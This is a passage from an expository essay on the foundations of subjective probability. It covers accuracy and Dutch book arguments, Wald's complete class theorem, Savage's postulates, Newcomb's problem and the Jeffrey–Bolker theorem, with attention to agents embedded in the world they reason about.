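Losing money seems like the wrong kind of reason to change a belief. De Finetti later gave a version of the argument in which incoherent credences are bad because they are needlessly inaccurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, such arguments differ from betting arguments in appealing only to what is good about beliefs as beliefs.

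We can penalize each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. The credences (0.6, 0.6) then have a total penalty of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whether or not it rains, while (0.5, 0.5) has a total penalty of 0.50 either way. The agent would therefore be more accurate with (0.5, 0.5) whatever the weather, so its credences are called accuracy-dominated. In the earlier picture, (0.5, 0.5) is the nearest point to (0.6, 0.6) on the line of coherent credences. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each end of the line by 0.02.

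The result depends on squaring the distance from the truth. If the penalty is the plain distance, (0.6, 0.6) has a total penalty of 1 in either case, and no other pair of credences has a lower total in both, because any pair's two totals add up to 2. Defenders of the argument reject plain distance because it rewards people for misreporting their credences. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give an example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* of someone with credence 0.6 in an event. With plain distance, her expected penalty is 0.48 if she reports 0.6 but only 0.47 if she reports 0.65. With squared distance, the figures are 0.24 and 0.2425, so she does better by reporting her actual credence.

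A penalty is strictly proper if reporting one's real credence always has the lowest expected penalty. Predd and colleagues prove that for any continuous, strictly proper penalty, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one, and no coherent set is dominated. Their proof replaces squared distance with a more general measure that satisfies a version of Pythagoras's theorem. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaces continuity with the weakest condition that suffices for this result. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that, for a broad class of strictly proper penalties, avoiding this kind of domination is equivalent to avoiding a Dutch book.

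The weak point is strict propriety, because its definition uses expected penalties calculated from probabilities. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss asks how someone who thinks that credences of (0.6, 0.6) can be rational should respond to the argument. The usual case for propriety is that someone with rational credences shouldn't expect other credences to be more accurate. By the same reasoning, someone with credences of (0.6, 0.6) shouldn't expect (0.5, 0.5) to be more accurate. But they surely should if (0.5, 0.5) has a lower penalty in every case, so a person who thinks (0.6, 0.6) can be rational will reject the penalty rather than the credences. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence, but not very much, for probabilism, the view that rational credences must be coherent. This seems right, since the argument mainly works on people who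 already think that only probabilities are rational.

### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a similar result about decisions. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state of the world and is lower in at least one. A Bayes rule minimizes expected loss for some probability distribution over the states. Roughly, Wald showed that every undominated rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, a result called the complete class theorem.

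In the simplest case there is nothing to observe. Suppose the losses are these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| Take nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Wear a raincoat | 4 | 1.5 |

Tossing a fair coin to choose between the umbrella and nothing beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, with an expected loss of 3.5 in rain and 1 when dry, although neither option does so alone. Correspondingly, no credence in rain makes the raincoat the best choice. The umbrella is best if the credence is above 2/7, and taking nothing is best if it is below.

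The basic theorem requires finitely many states and an agent that can randomize. Randomizing fills in the gaps between the options' losses, so a separating line again exists, and its slope gives the probabilities. If the set of achievable losses also includes its lower boundary and the losses can't fall without limit, every dominated rule is dominated by some undominated rule. In the other direction, a Bayes rule is undominated if its distribution gives every state a positive probability.

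With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions on the losses and the available actions, and some undominated rules are limits of Bayes rules without being Bayes rules themselves. Suppose you measure an unknown length with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve. Using the reading as your estimate is undominated if the loss is the squared error, but no probability distribution over lengths makes it the best rule. It is the limit of the best rules for wider and wider distributions.

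Wald's theorem takes as given the losses and the probability of each observation in each state. The distribution it yields also need not match the agent's beliefs. Someone who takes an umbrella despite being 99% sure it will stay dry is following an undominated rule. We can describe her as maximizing expected utility, but only by assigning her a credence in rain that she doesn't have.

### From a sure loss to a fault in the beliefs

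An incoherent agent can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet, as it could refuse the trades in a money pump, or by never meeting a clever bookmaker. It might even profit, because, as the philosopher Alan Hájek observed, reversing a set of bets that guarantees a loss guarantees a gain. The agent with prices of $0.60 could sell both bets for $1.20 and pay out only $1. Hájek called this a Czech book, and it seems to show that incoherence can help an agent as much as hurt it. His reply is to assume that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. A coherent agent will then also take a sure gain when someone offers one, for example by buying both bets for $0.40 each, but only an incoherent agent will accept a sure loss.

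Many defenders see the loss as only a symptom of inconsistency. Ramsey thought that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The agent in the rain example would pay $1.20 for two bets that are together worth exactly $1, and it could work this out without a bookmaker. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, not every incoherent agent values the same option in two ways. Someone who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard it was proved, may simply have one credence that is too low.

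The argument also assumes that the value of money is proportional to its amount. Most people who would pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 wouldn't pay $60,000 for one that pays $100,000. De Finetti kept the stakes small to avoid this problem, though Ramsey pointed out that people may not care about small amounts. Stating the bets in utility instead of money avoids both problems, but then we need a utility scale before we have probabilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes from lotteries whose probabilities are already given.

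A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Stating the payoffs in utility doesn't fully solve this, because an agent can also value combinations of bets by a different rule. Under one rule Pruss discusses, the agent starts with a gamble's lowest possible payoff and adds each increase to the next payoff, multiplied by its credence that it will get more than the lower one. If its credences in a proposition and its negation are both 0.6, a $1 bet on either is worth $0 + 1 \times 0.6 = \$0.60$. But the two bets together pay $1 for certain, so they are worth only $1. The agent will buy either bet for $0.60 but then refuse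 the other at that price.

This agent is incoherent but can't be exploited in the way de Finetti described. Anyone who objects to it has to argue that the value of a bet shouldn't depend on the agent's other bets. That is an assumption about preferences, similar to the Independence axiom, and the sure-loss argument doesn't establish it.

The philosopher Brian Hedden found another assumption in the step from credences to prices. The standard argument says that an agent with credence 0.6 in rain should consider $0.60 a fair price for the rain bet, because the expected gain at that price is zero. But this calculation gives "no rain" a weight of 0.4, while the agent's credence in it is also 0.6. If we use both of the agent's credences, the expected gain from buying the rain bet at price $q$ is $0.6(1-q) - 0.6q$, which is zero when $q$ is $0.50. The fair price of the no-rain bet is also $0.50,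 so the agent is no longer vulnerable to the Dutch book.

### Which cases count as possible

Dutch books guarantee a loss, but the philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* that "guaranteed" can mean many things. It could mean that the agent loses in every possible world. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair, and on a common view of names, they could not have been different people. Anyone less than certain that they were the same man will therefore accept a bet that loses in every possible world, but that person may just not have read much about Orwell. Another interpretation counts only worlds in which the agent has its actual credences. An agent that is unsure of its own credences is then open to a Dutch book. If it has credence 0.5 in some statement but is only 90% sure that it does, it will sell for $0.90 a bet that pays $1 if it has that credence,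 and it will lose $0.10 in every world that counts.

Mahtani considers several ways to deal with these interpretations. We could call an agent irrational if any of them makes it exploitable, but under one interpretation only the actual world counts, so nearly everyone would be irrational for not being certain of the truth. If we instead required all of them to make the agent exploitable, nobody would be irrational. We could allow a different sense of "irrational" for each interpretation, but then the word would lose its meaning. We could also choose the interpretation that classifies the right agents as irrational, but we would have to know already which agents those are. Mahtani concludes that neither Dutch books nor accuracy can justify any principle of rationality.

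Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, reaches the more limited conclusion that the accuracy argument needs some further principle about evidence. The proof works only if every case it considers obeys classical logic. If the other cases are excluded just because they can't be true, then a world in which George Orwell wasn't Eric Blair must be excluded too. A concern for truth alone would therefore require people to be certain of facts they can only learn from evidence.

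Mahtani's argument defeats any attempt to derive a standard of rationality from sure loss alone. It is less damaging to the conditional claim that if an agent regards certain cases as the only possible ones, then prices that lose money in all of them are bad by its own standards. Few people would dispute what the cases are for rain tomorrow. The conditional claim can also allow for an agent's limited knowledge and reasoning, but it can't determine which cases the agent ought to regard as possible.

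### When the agent's bets are part of the world

The proof fixes the possible values of $w$ in the agent's gain, $\sum_i s_i(w_i - p_i)$, before varying the prices $p$ and quantities $s$. Predd and colleagues also fix the events before comparing credences. This makes sense for an agent that watches the world from outside, but an embedded agent's prices and bets are events in the world, so $w$ may depend on $p$ and $s$.

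An incoherent agent still loses when this happens, because its Dutch book loses in every case, including whichever case the betting brings about. But a coherent agent can now be made to lose too. Suppose an agent offers a price of $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if a parcel arrives by noon. If the opponent is the courier, they can sell the bet and arrive late, or buy it and arrive on time, and the agent loses $0.50 either way. The courier can profit at any price $q$, because selling wins $q$, buying wins $1 - q$, and at least one of these is positive. Bets on the agent's own choices can have the same problem, because taking the bet may change the choice.

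Accuracy arguments have a parallel problem when a credence affects its own truth. Suppose a tightrope walker has credence 0.9 that she will get across and 0.2 that she won't, and she will get across only if her credence that she will is at least 0.9. She gets across, and her penalty is 0.05. The nearest coherent credences, 0.85 and 0.15, have a lower penalty whether or not she gets across. But if she adopts them, she will fall and her penalty will be 1.445. Dominance compares penalties within each case, and here changing her credences changes which case is true. Credences of 1 and 0 would be coherent and perfectly accurate, so the example doesn't justify incoherence. Wald's theorem has the same limitation, because it assumes that the choice of rule doesn't affect the state of the world.

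The loss also depends on someone settling the bets. A bet on an event in a distant galaxy may never be settled, because nobody may ever find out what happened, and an agent can't collect on a bet that pays if it is destroyed tonight. If the agent cares only about its own winnings, it should pay nothing for that second bet, however likely it thinks its destruction is, so the price it would pay doesn't measure its credence.

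Finally, a loss shows a fault in the agent's beliefs only if the opponent could have planned it without knowing more than the agent does. Anyone can lose to an opponent who has already seen the result. Embedded agents are especially vulnerable to better-informed opponents because others can inspect them. If the agent is a computer program, an opponent with a copy can run it to learn what the agent will choose.

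A better-informed opponent's advantage may also come only from faster calculation. An agent that has not had time to compute some digit of π might reasonably have credence 0.5 that the digit is even. Someone who has computed it knows which side of the bet to take, and the agent's loss is then mathematically necessary. De Finetti's standard counts this as a Dutch book if the possible cases must obey mathematics. Logical induction, a method for assigning credences to unproved mathematical statements, uses a weaker standard that considers only opponents who can compute their bets efficiently.

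## Deriving both from preferences over acts: Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed probabilities before they could measure utility, and de Finetti's bets work properly only if their stakes are in utility. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, avoided this circularity by deriving both probability and utility from a single set of preferences. To do so, he separated what the agent does from what it has beliefs about, and this separation causes most of the trouble for an agent that is part of the world.

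### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's theory, a state describes every feature of the world that matters to the decision. An outcome describes everything about the result that the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state.

Savage's best-known example involves making an omelet. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left him to finish making it. A sixth egg may be rotten.

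| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

In the theory, an act is nothing more than its row in the table. The agent has preferences among rows, and Savage's seven postulates restrict those preferences:

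- **P1.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **P2.** If two acts have the same outcomes in some of the states, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- **P3.** Learning that an event has happened doesn't change which of two outcomes the agent prefers, unless it had treated the event as virtually impossible.
- **P4.** Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
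- **P5.** The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- **P6.** If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome on any one of them, to anything at all, would not affect the preference.
- **P7.** If an act is at least as good as every outcome that a second act might yield, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at least as bad", and when the agent takes some event as given.

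P2 expresses what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted. But the common choices in Allais's example violate P2, because tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, and changing that shared payment reverses many people's preference. Savage was less sure about Completeness, which is part of P1. He considered dropping it, but guessed that this would be "a blind alley".

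### From bets to a probability

The proof starts by defining "more likely" in terms of bets. The agent finds rain more likely than snow if it would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize. P4 ensures that this preference is the same for every prize. P2 ensures that adding the same separate event to both sides doesn't change the ranking, so if rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or fog" is more likely than "snow or fog", provided that at most one of the three can happen.

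An ordering can obey these rules without matching any probability. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, mention a counterexample with only five states, which Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published in 1959. The agent in it makes these four comparisons:

| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| State 4 | State 1 or 3 |
| State 2 or 3 | State 1 or 4 |
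| State 1 or 5 | State 3 or 4 |
| State 1, 3 or 4 | State 2 or 5 |

Suppose the agent had a probability for each state, and we added up each column. States 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in both columns, and states 2 and 5 appear once, so the totals would be equal. But every entry on the left is supposed to be less probable than the one beside it, which would make the left total smaller, so no assignment of probabilities fits.

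P6 excludes this agent. It implies that if one event is more likely than another, the agent can find events so unlikely, such as particular long sequences of coin tosses, that adding any one of them to the less likely event would still leave it less likely. Savage used such events to split any event into two almost equally likely parts, with a leftover piece he could make as unlikely as he wanted. Repeating this ten times gives 1,024 almost equally likely pieces. An event that is more likely than 358 of them together but less likely than 359 must then have a probability of about 0.35. Finer and finer divisions narrow the range to a single number.

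With a probability in hand, Savage could treat acts with finitely many outcomes like von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries and derive utilities in much the same way. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states the full theorem: preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if they match the expected utilities given by a unique finitely additive probability $P$ and a bounded utility $u$. For acts $f$ and $g$ with finitely many outcomes, this means

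$$f \preceq g \iff \sum_o P(f \text{ yields } o)\,u(o) \le \sum_o P(g \text{ yields } o)\,u(o).$$

As Suppes objected, P6 requires infinitely many states. With finitely many, one would be the least likely state that the agent still took seriously, and the agent couldn't divide the states into events that were all less likely than that one. Savage's own proof needs uncountably many states, as many as there are points on a line. Gaifman and Liu found a proof that works with a countable infinity. They also showed how to satisfy P6 by repeatedly splitting the states of a finite problem, but this works only if some probability already fits the agent's comparisons.

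The agent with five states therefore escapes Savage's theorem much as Halpern's agent escapes Cox's. Its comparisons obey the rules for its states, and we can fault them only by asking it to consider something else, such as a series of coin tosses. Even when a probability function does fit an agent's comparisons in a finite problem, a range of others usually fits too. John's choice of act might show that he thinks the egg is probably good, but not whether his credence is 0.8 or 0.85.

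### Acts that nobody could perform

In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that the agent has preferences among all functions from states to outcomes. These include constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. For example, one yields a six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Savage needs constant acts because he ranks outcomes by ranking the acts that guarantee them. Gaifman and Liu point out that he never stated his assumption that every outcome has a constant act. The agent can perhaps imagine a miracle that makes a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one, but would also have to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside real options.

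One could try to avoid miracles by describing outcomes less specifically, but then P3 may fail. Savage imagined someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If the outcomes are "has a bathing suit" and "has a tennis racket", both are possible wherever the picnic takes place. But the person may prefer the bathing suit in general and the racket if the picnic isn't near water, which violates P3. Savage replied that buying the bathing suit is really an act, and that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends. This preserves P3, but now a constant act has to provide a refreshing swim at a picnic with no water. Adding detail to outcomes to satisfy P3 makes them possible in fewer states.

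Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough if every act has finitely many outcomes. The worse constant outcome gets utility 0 and the better one gets utility 1. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, we use an act that yields the omelet if the egg is good and the worse constant outcome if it is rotten. Suppose John's credence that the egg is good is 0.8, and he is indifferent between this act and a 0.6 chance of the better constant outcome with a 0.4 chance of the worse one. Then the omelet has utility 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and John never had to imagine making it with a rotten egg. This is a big improvement, but he must still rank acts that combine pieces of other acts in ways he could never bring about.

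*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the larger set of acts by arguing that we can add hypothetical options without changing any of the agent's original preferences. That is true, but when the original preferences fit many probabilities, the agent's preferences among the hypothetical acts single out one of them. If the agent has no such preferences, we have chosen its credence by adding them. Watching the agent would not settle the matter either, because, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, finite data never include preferences over all acts.

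### Different probabilities for the same preferences

Even an agent with all the required preferences may not have the credences that Savage's theorem assigns to it. Suppose an agent is always indifferent between winning a prize if the home team wins and winning the same prize if it loses. On Savage's account, its credence in a win is 1/2. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why other credences fit equally well. We can instead give the agent a credence of 1/3 in a win and 2/3 in a loss, and multiply its utilities by 1.5 if the team wins and by 0.75 if it loses. For an act that yields $x$ after a win and $y$ after a loss,

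$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1.5\,u(x) + \tfrac23 \cdot 0.75\,u(y) = \tfrac12\,u(x) + \tfrac12\,u(y).$$

Every act keeps its expected utility, so every preference stays the same. The agent might be a fan who expects a loss but would enjoy a prize twice as much after a win. With other multipliers, any credence strictly between 0 and 1 would fit the same preferences.

P3 and P4 don't exclude the fan, though they seem to. P3 requires outcomes to have the same order in every state, and multiplying utilities by a positive number preserves their order. More generally, the postulates concern only preferences, so they can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same preferences. Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

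This doesn't make the agent incoherent, since 1/3 and 2/3 obey the probability laws just as 1/2 and 1/2 do. But it undermines the claim that the theorem reveals what the agent believes. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that descriptions like these can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

We may learn more about an agent's credences if it can influence the states, which Savage assumed it could not. Suppose the agent plays for the home team and tries harder when it has bet on a win, which raises the chance of a win from 1/2 to 4/5. To describe its bets on a win with the fan's multipliers, we would need credences of $0.8/1.5 = 8/15$ and $0.2/0.75 = 4/15$. These add up to 4/5 rather than 1, so the fan's description no longer fits. Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that any disutility of exerting influence is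 the same for every act, and that utility may vary with the state but only in the same way for every act. He also shows that some agents that don't maximize expected utility reveal their beliefs even without influence. The problem remains for Savage's own agent, which maximizes expected utility and can't influence the states.

### Small worlds

In Savage's theory, an agent decides once and for all by choosing an act that specifies what to do in every contingency, in keeping with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken literally, this would mean planning one's whole life in advance and in full detail. Binmore (2017) notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, a simplified description that includes only a few of the differences between possible states. Savage admitted he could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world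 and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

A poorly chosen small world can lead to the wrong probabilities. An outcome in a small world, such as owning a tennis racket, is really more like an act, because its value depends on facts that the description omits. Savage recognized that a small world can therefore satisfy all his postulates and still give an event a different probability from the one it has in a more detailed description.

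For example, suppose a village fair will hold a raffle. If it rains, fewer people will come, so each ticket will have a 2% chance of winning instead of 1%. Someone with credence 1/3 in rain will be indifferent between getting a ticket if it rains and getting one if it stays dry, because a third of 2% equals two thirds of 1%. In a small world where the outcomes are numbers of tickets, the theorem gives rain a probability of 1/2. If the small world also includes which ticket wins, and the outcomes are winning and not winning the prize, the theorem gives rain a probability of 1/3. The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, and their preferences satisfy the postulates in both, as long as we add enough coin tosses for P6. The first small world leaves out that tickets are worth more if it rains, just as Savage's account of the football fan leaves out the fan's greater enjoyment after a win.

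Small worlds can also mislead an agent by omitting states. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) points out that if the set of states is unrealistically small, some acts will wrongly seem dominated. For example, someone who leaves out fires will think that fire insurance is a pure waste of money. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2016) extends the theorem to agents that later become aware of new states and outcomes.

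An embedded agent can only use small worlds, because it is smaller than the world it is in. It can add detail to a small world and check whether its probabilities change, as the raffle player's would. If they don't, that is only limited evidence that they would stay the same if it added more detail.

### Beliefs that the theorem leaves out

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes two conditions for a framework that treats the agent as part of the physical world. Richness requires the framework to include every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself. Austerity requires it to include only events the agent thinks are possible. Savage's framework violates austerity because it requires the agent to rank acts it thinks are impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. It also violates richness because it leaves out the agent's credences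 about which act it will choose.

In the omelet example, the events are "the egg is good", "the egg is rotten", and the trivial ones that are certain or impossible. "John breaks the egg into the bowl" is not among them, because he could do that in either state. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that nothing that depends on the agent's acts is an event. When the egg is rotten, there will be an omelet if John throws it away and none if he breaks it into the bowl. So "there will be an omelet" isn't an event either, and the theorem assigns it no probability, although John surely has some idea of whether there will be one.

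John could therefore satisfy all seven postulates and have a credence of 0.9 that there will be an omelet and 0.9 that there won't. His preferences among acts would not reveal this incoherence. Elliott argues that extending Savage's probability to the missing propositions doesn't fix the problem, because many extensions fit the agent's preferences equally well and some of them violate the probability laws. We can't exclude those extensions just for violating the laws, since the argument was supposed to show that rational credences obey the laws.

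Elliott's objection applies to nearly every theorem that treats acts as functions from states to outcomes, including some later versions of Savage's theorem that let the states depend on the acts. The problem arises whenever even one state is compatible both with performing an act and with not performing it. If no state were like this, each state would determine what the agent does, and there would be no point in comparing how different acts would turn out in the same state.

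An embedded agent would lack many beliefs. If we take "Look before you leap" literally, all of its future choices are parts of one act, so it has no credences about anything it will do. In a small world, we can treat tomorrow's choices as states, but the agent still has no credences about today's choice or whatever depends on it. Some philosophers welcome this result because they think an agent has no credences about its own acts while deliberating. If they are wrong, Savage's theorem can justify at most some of an embedded agent's credences.

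### When the state depends on the act

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* spells out another assumption, that neither the available options nor the agent's choice alters the state. This assumption matters for a student who values passing an exam at 10 and avoiding study at 2. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying seems better in both.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
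| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

This is bad advice if studying raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. The usual solution is to choose states that the student can't affect, each specifying what would happen under each act. Suppose the student has credence 0.3 in "would pass either way", 0.5 in "would pass only after studying", and 0.2 in "would fail either way". Then the expected utility of studying is $0.8 \times 10 - 2 = 6$, and that of not studying is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$.

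This solution has two drawbacks. Three acts with ten possible results each would require $10^3$, or 1,000, such states. Savage's derivation also relies on preferences among bets on states, and nobody could settle a bet on "would pass only after studying", because the student will either study or not, and if she studies and passes, we will never find out whether she would have passed without studying.

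Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, makes it harder to decide which states to use. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left that box empty if it expected you to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

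If the states are the two possible predictions, taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

But we could also divide the possibilities according to whether the prediction is right.

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
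| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The expected payoff is now $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The acts and possible payoffs are the same, but maximizing expected payoff now means taking one box instead of both.

Causal decision theorists reply that the states must be causally independent of the acts, as in the exam example. The predictor made its prediction yesterday and nothing you do can change it, so they conclude that the first table is correct and you should take both boxes. In the second table, your choice affects the state, because if the predictor expected you to take one box, taking both would make the prediction wrong. Those who favour taking one box can reply that the second table has the relevant kind of independence, since the prediction is equally likely to be right whichever act you choose. Savage's postulates do not settle this dispute, because they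 apply only after we have chosen the states.

The causal reply is weaker if the agent knows its own workings. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, and the predictor ran an exact copy of it with the same inputs. The result of that run is in the past, so it qualifies as a causally independent state. But if the copy took one box, the agent will too, so taking both boxes and getting $1,001,000 is impossible. Savage's framework still requires the agent to assign an outcome to that combination, and the argument that taking both boxes is always better relies on that outcome. Causal decision theorists can accept this, because they evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, even if the agent is certain not to. An agent that insists on austerity would have to reject at least some versions of causal decision theory.

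## Deriving both from preferences over propositions: the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Savage's agent can have credences about an egg but none about what it will do with the egg. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. "The egg is rotten", "John breaks the egg into the bowl" and "there will be an omelet" are all the same kind of thing, so John can have a credence in each and a preference between any two. The mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms for such preferences and proved that they yield a probability and a utility. The agent has to consider far fewer strange possibilities than in Savage's theorem, but its preferences determine its credences less precisely.

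### Preferences about news

In Jeffrey's theory, preferring one proposition to another means that you would rather learn that it is true. The desirability of a proposition $A$, written $U(A)$, measures how welcome this news would be. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose Carol is a finalist in a piano competition. Her credence is 0.1 that she will win, 0.2 that Alan will, and 0.1 that Bea will, with the rest spread over other finalists. Winning is worth 6 to her, and a win for Alan or Bea is worth 0. The news "Alan or Carol won" is then worth 2, and "Bea or Carol won" is worth 3. Carol would rather hear "Bea or Carol won" because she thinks Bea is less likely to win than Alan.

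Jeffrey's theory has no equivalent of Savage's outcomes, such as the refreshing swim. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how good the swim seems depends on how likely cramp and drowning seem. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition's desirability likewise depends on probabilities, because it is an average of the desirabilities of more specific propositions, weighted by how probable they are.

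Joining two propositions with "or" also differs from making a gamble out of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent can mix two prizes in any proportion, but Jeffrey's propositions keep the probabilities they already have. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, adapts an example from Jeffrey. Most people would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. But "there will be a nuclear war or fine weather" is much better news than "there will be a nuclear war or I will receive a billion dollars", because the money is so unlikely that anyone who learned the second would expect war. Adding the same possibility to both sides can therefore reverse a preference, so the obvious counterpart of the Independence axiom fails.

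### Bolker's axioms

The propositions form an algebra: if it contains $A$ and $B$, it also contains "not-$A$", "$A$ and $B$" and "$A$ or $B$". The agent ranks all of them except the contradiction. Bolker's axioms are these:

1. Ordering: the agent can compare any two propositions, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Averaging: suppose $A$ and $B$ can't both be true. If the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, then "$A$ or $B$" ranks strictly between them. If it is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, it is also indifferent between each of them and "$A$ or $B$".
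3. Impartiality: suppose $A$ and $B$ can't both be true and the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose also that it is indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$", for some $C$ that is incompatible with both and not equally good. Then it is indifferent between "$A$ or $D$" and "$B$ or $D$" for every $D$ incompatible with both.
4. Continuity: take a sequence of propositions, each implied by the one before, and the most specific proposition that they all imply. If this limit ranks strictly between two other propositions, so does every member of the sequence from some point on. The same holds for sequences that get more specific.
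5. Structure of the algebra: it is atomless, so that we can split every proposition except the contradiction into more specific ones. It is also complete, which here means that any set of propositions in the algebra, even an infinite one, has a disjunction in the algebra.

Impartiality is the least obvious of these. It requires a test of equal probability to give the same answer whichever third candidate we use. Carol doesn't mind whether Alan or Bea wins, so if she thought them equally likely to win, "Alan or Carol won" and "Bea or Carol won" would be equally good news to her. They aren't, because she thinks Alan is more likely to win. We could run the same test with Dan, whose victory she would hate. "Alan or Dan won" would be better news than "Bea or Dan won", so we would again conclude that she doesn't think Alan and Bea equally likely to win.

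This explanation makes sense only if we already think of desirability as a probability-weighted average, which is what the axioms were supposed to establish. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, but adds that Savage's P4, which tests whether events are equally probable by swapping prizes, has exactly the same problem. Demski tentatively put Averaging in his top tier of axioms, those whose violation makes an agent worse off by its own standards, and treated Impartiality as structural.

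Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, supplied the mathematics, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, applied it to Jeffrey's theory. If preferences satisfy the axioms, there are two functions, $P$ and $\nu$, such that the agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$ exactly when

$$\frac{\nu(A)}{P(A)} \ge \frac{\nu(B)}{P(B)}.$$

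Here $P$ is a probability. Like $P$, $\nu$ is additive over incompatible propositions, but it can be negative. The desirability of $A$ is $U(A) = \nu(A)/P(A)$, and Jeffrey's averaging formula follows immediately.

Because the algebra is atomless, we can repeatedly divide a proposition into equally desirable and equally likely parts, much as Savage divided events. This lets us measure the probability of one proposition as a fraction of another's, provided that the two are equally desirable. Comparing the probabilities of propositions that differ in desirability is harder, and the theorem only partly achieves it.

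### Different credences behind the same preferences

Let $T$ be the proposition that is certain to be true. According to Bolker's uniqueness theorem, another probability $P'$ and desirability $U'$ represent the same preferences as $P$ and $U$ if and only if there are numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ such that, for every proposition $A$,

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(c\,U(A) + d\big), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{a\,U(A) + b}{c\,U(A) + d},$$

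with $ad - bc > 0$, $c\,U(T) + d = 1$, and $c\,U(A) + d > 0$ for every $A$.

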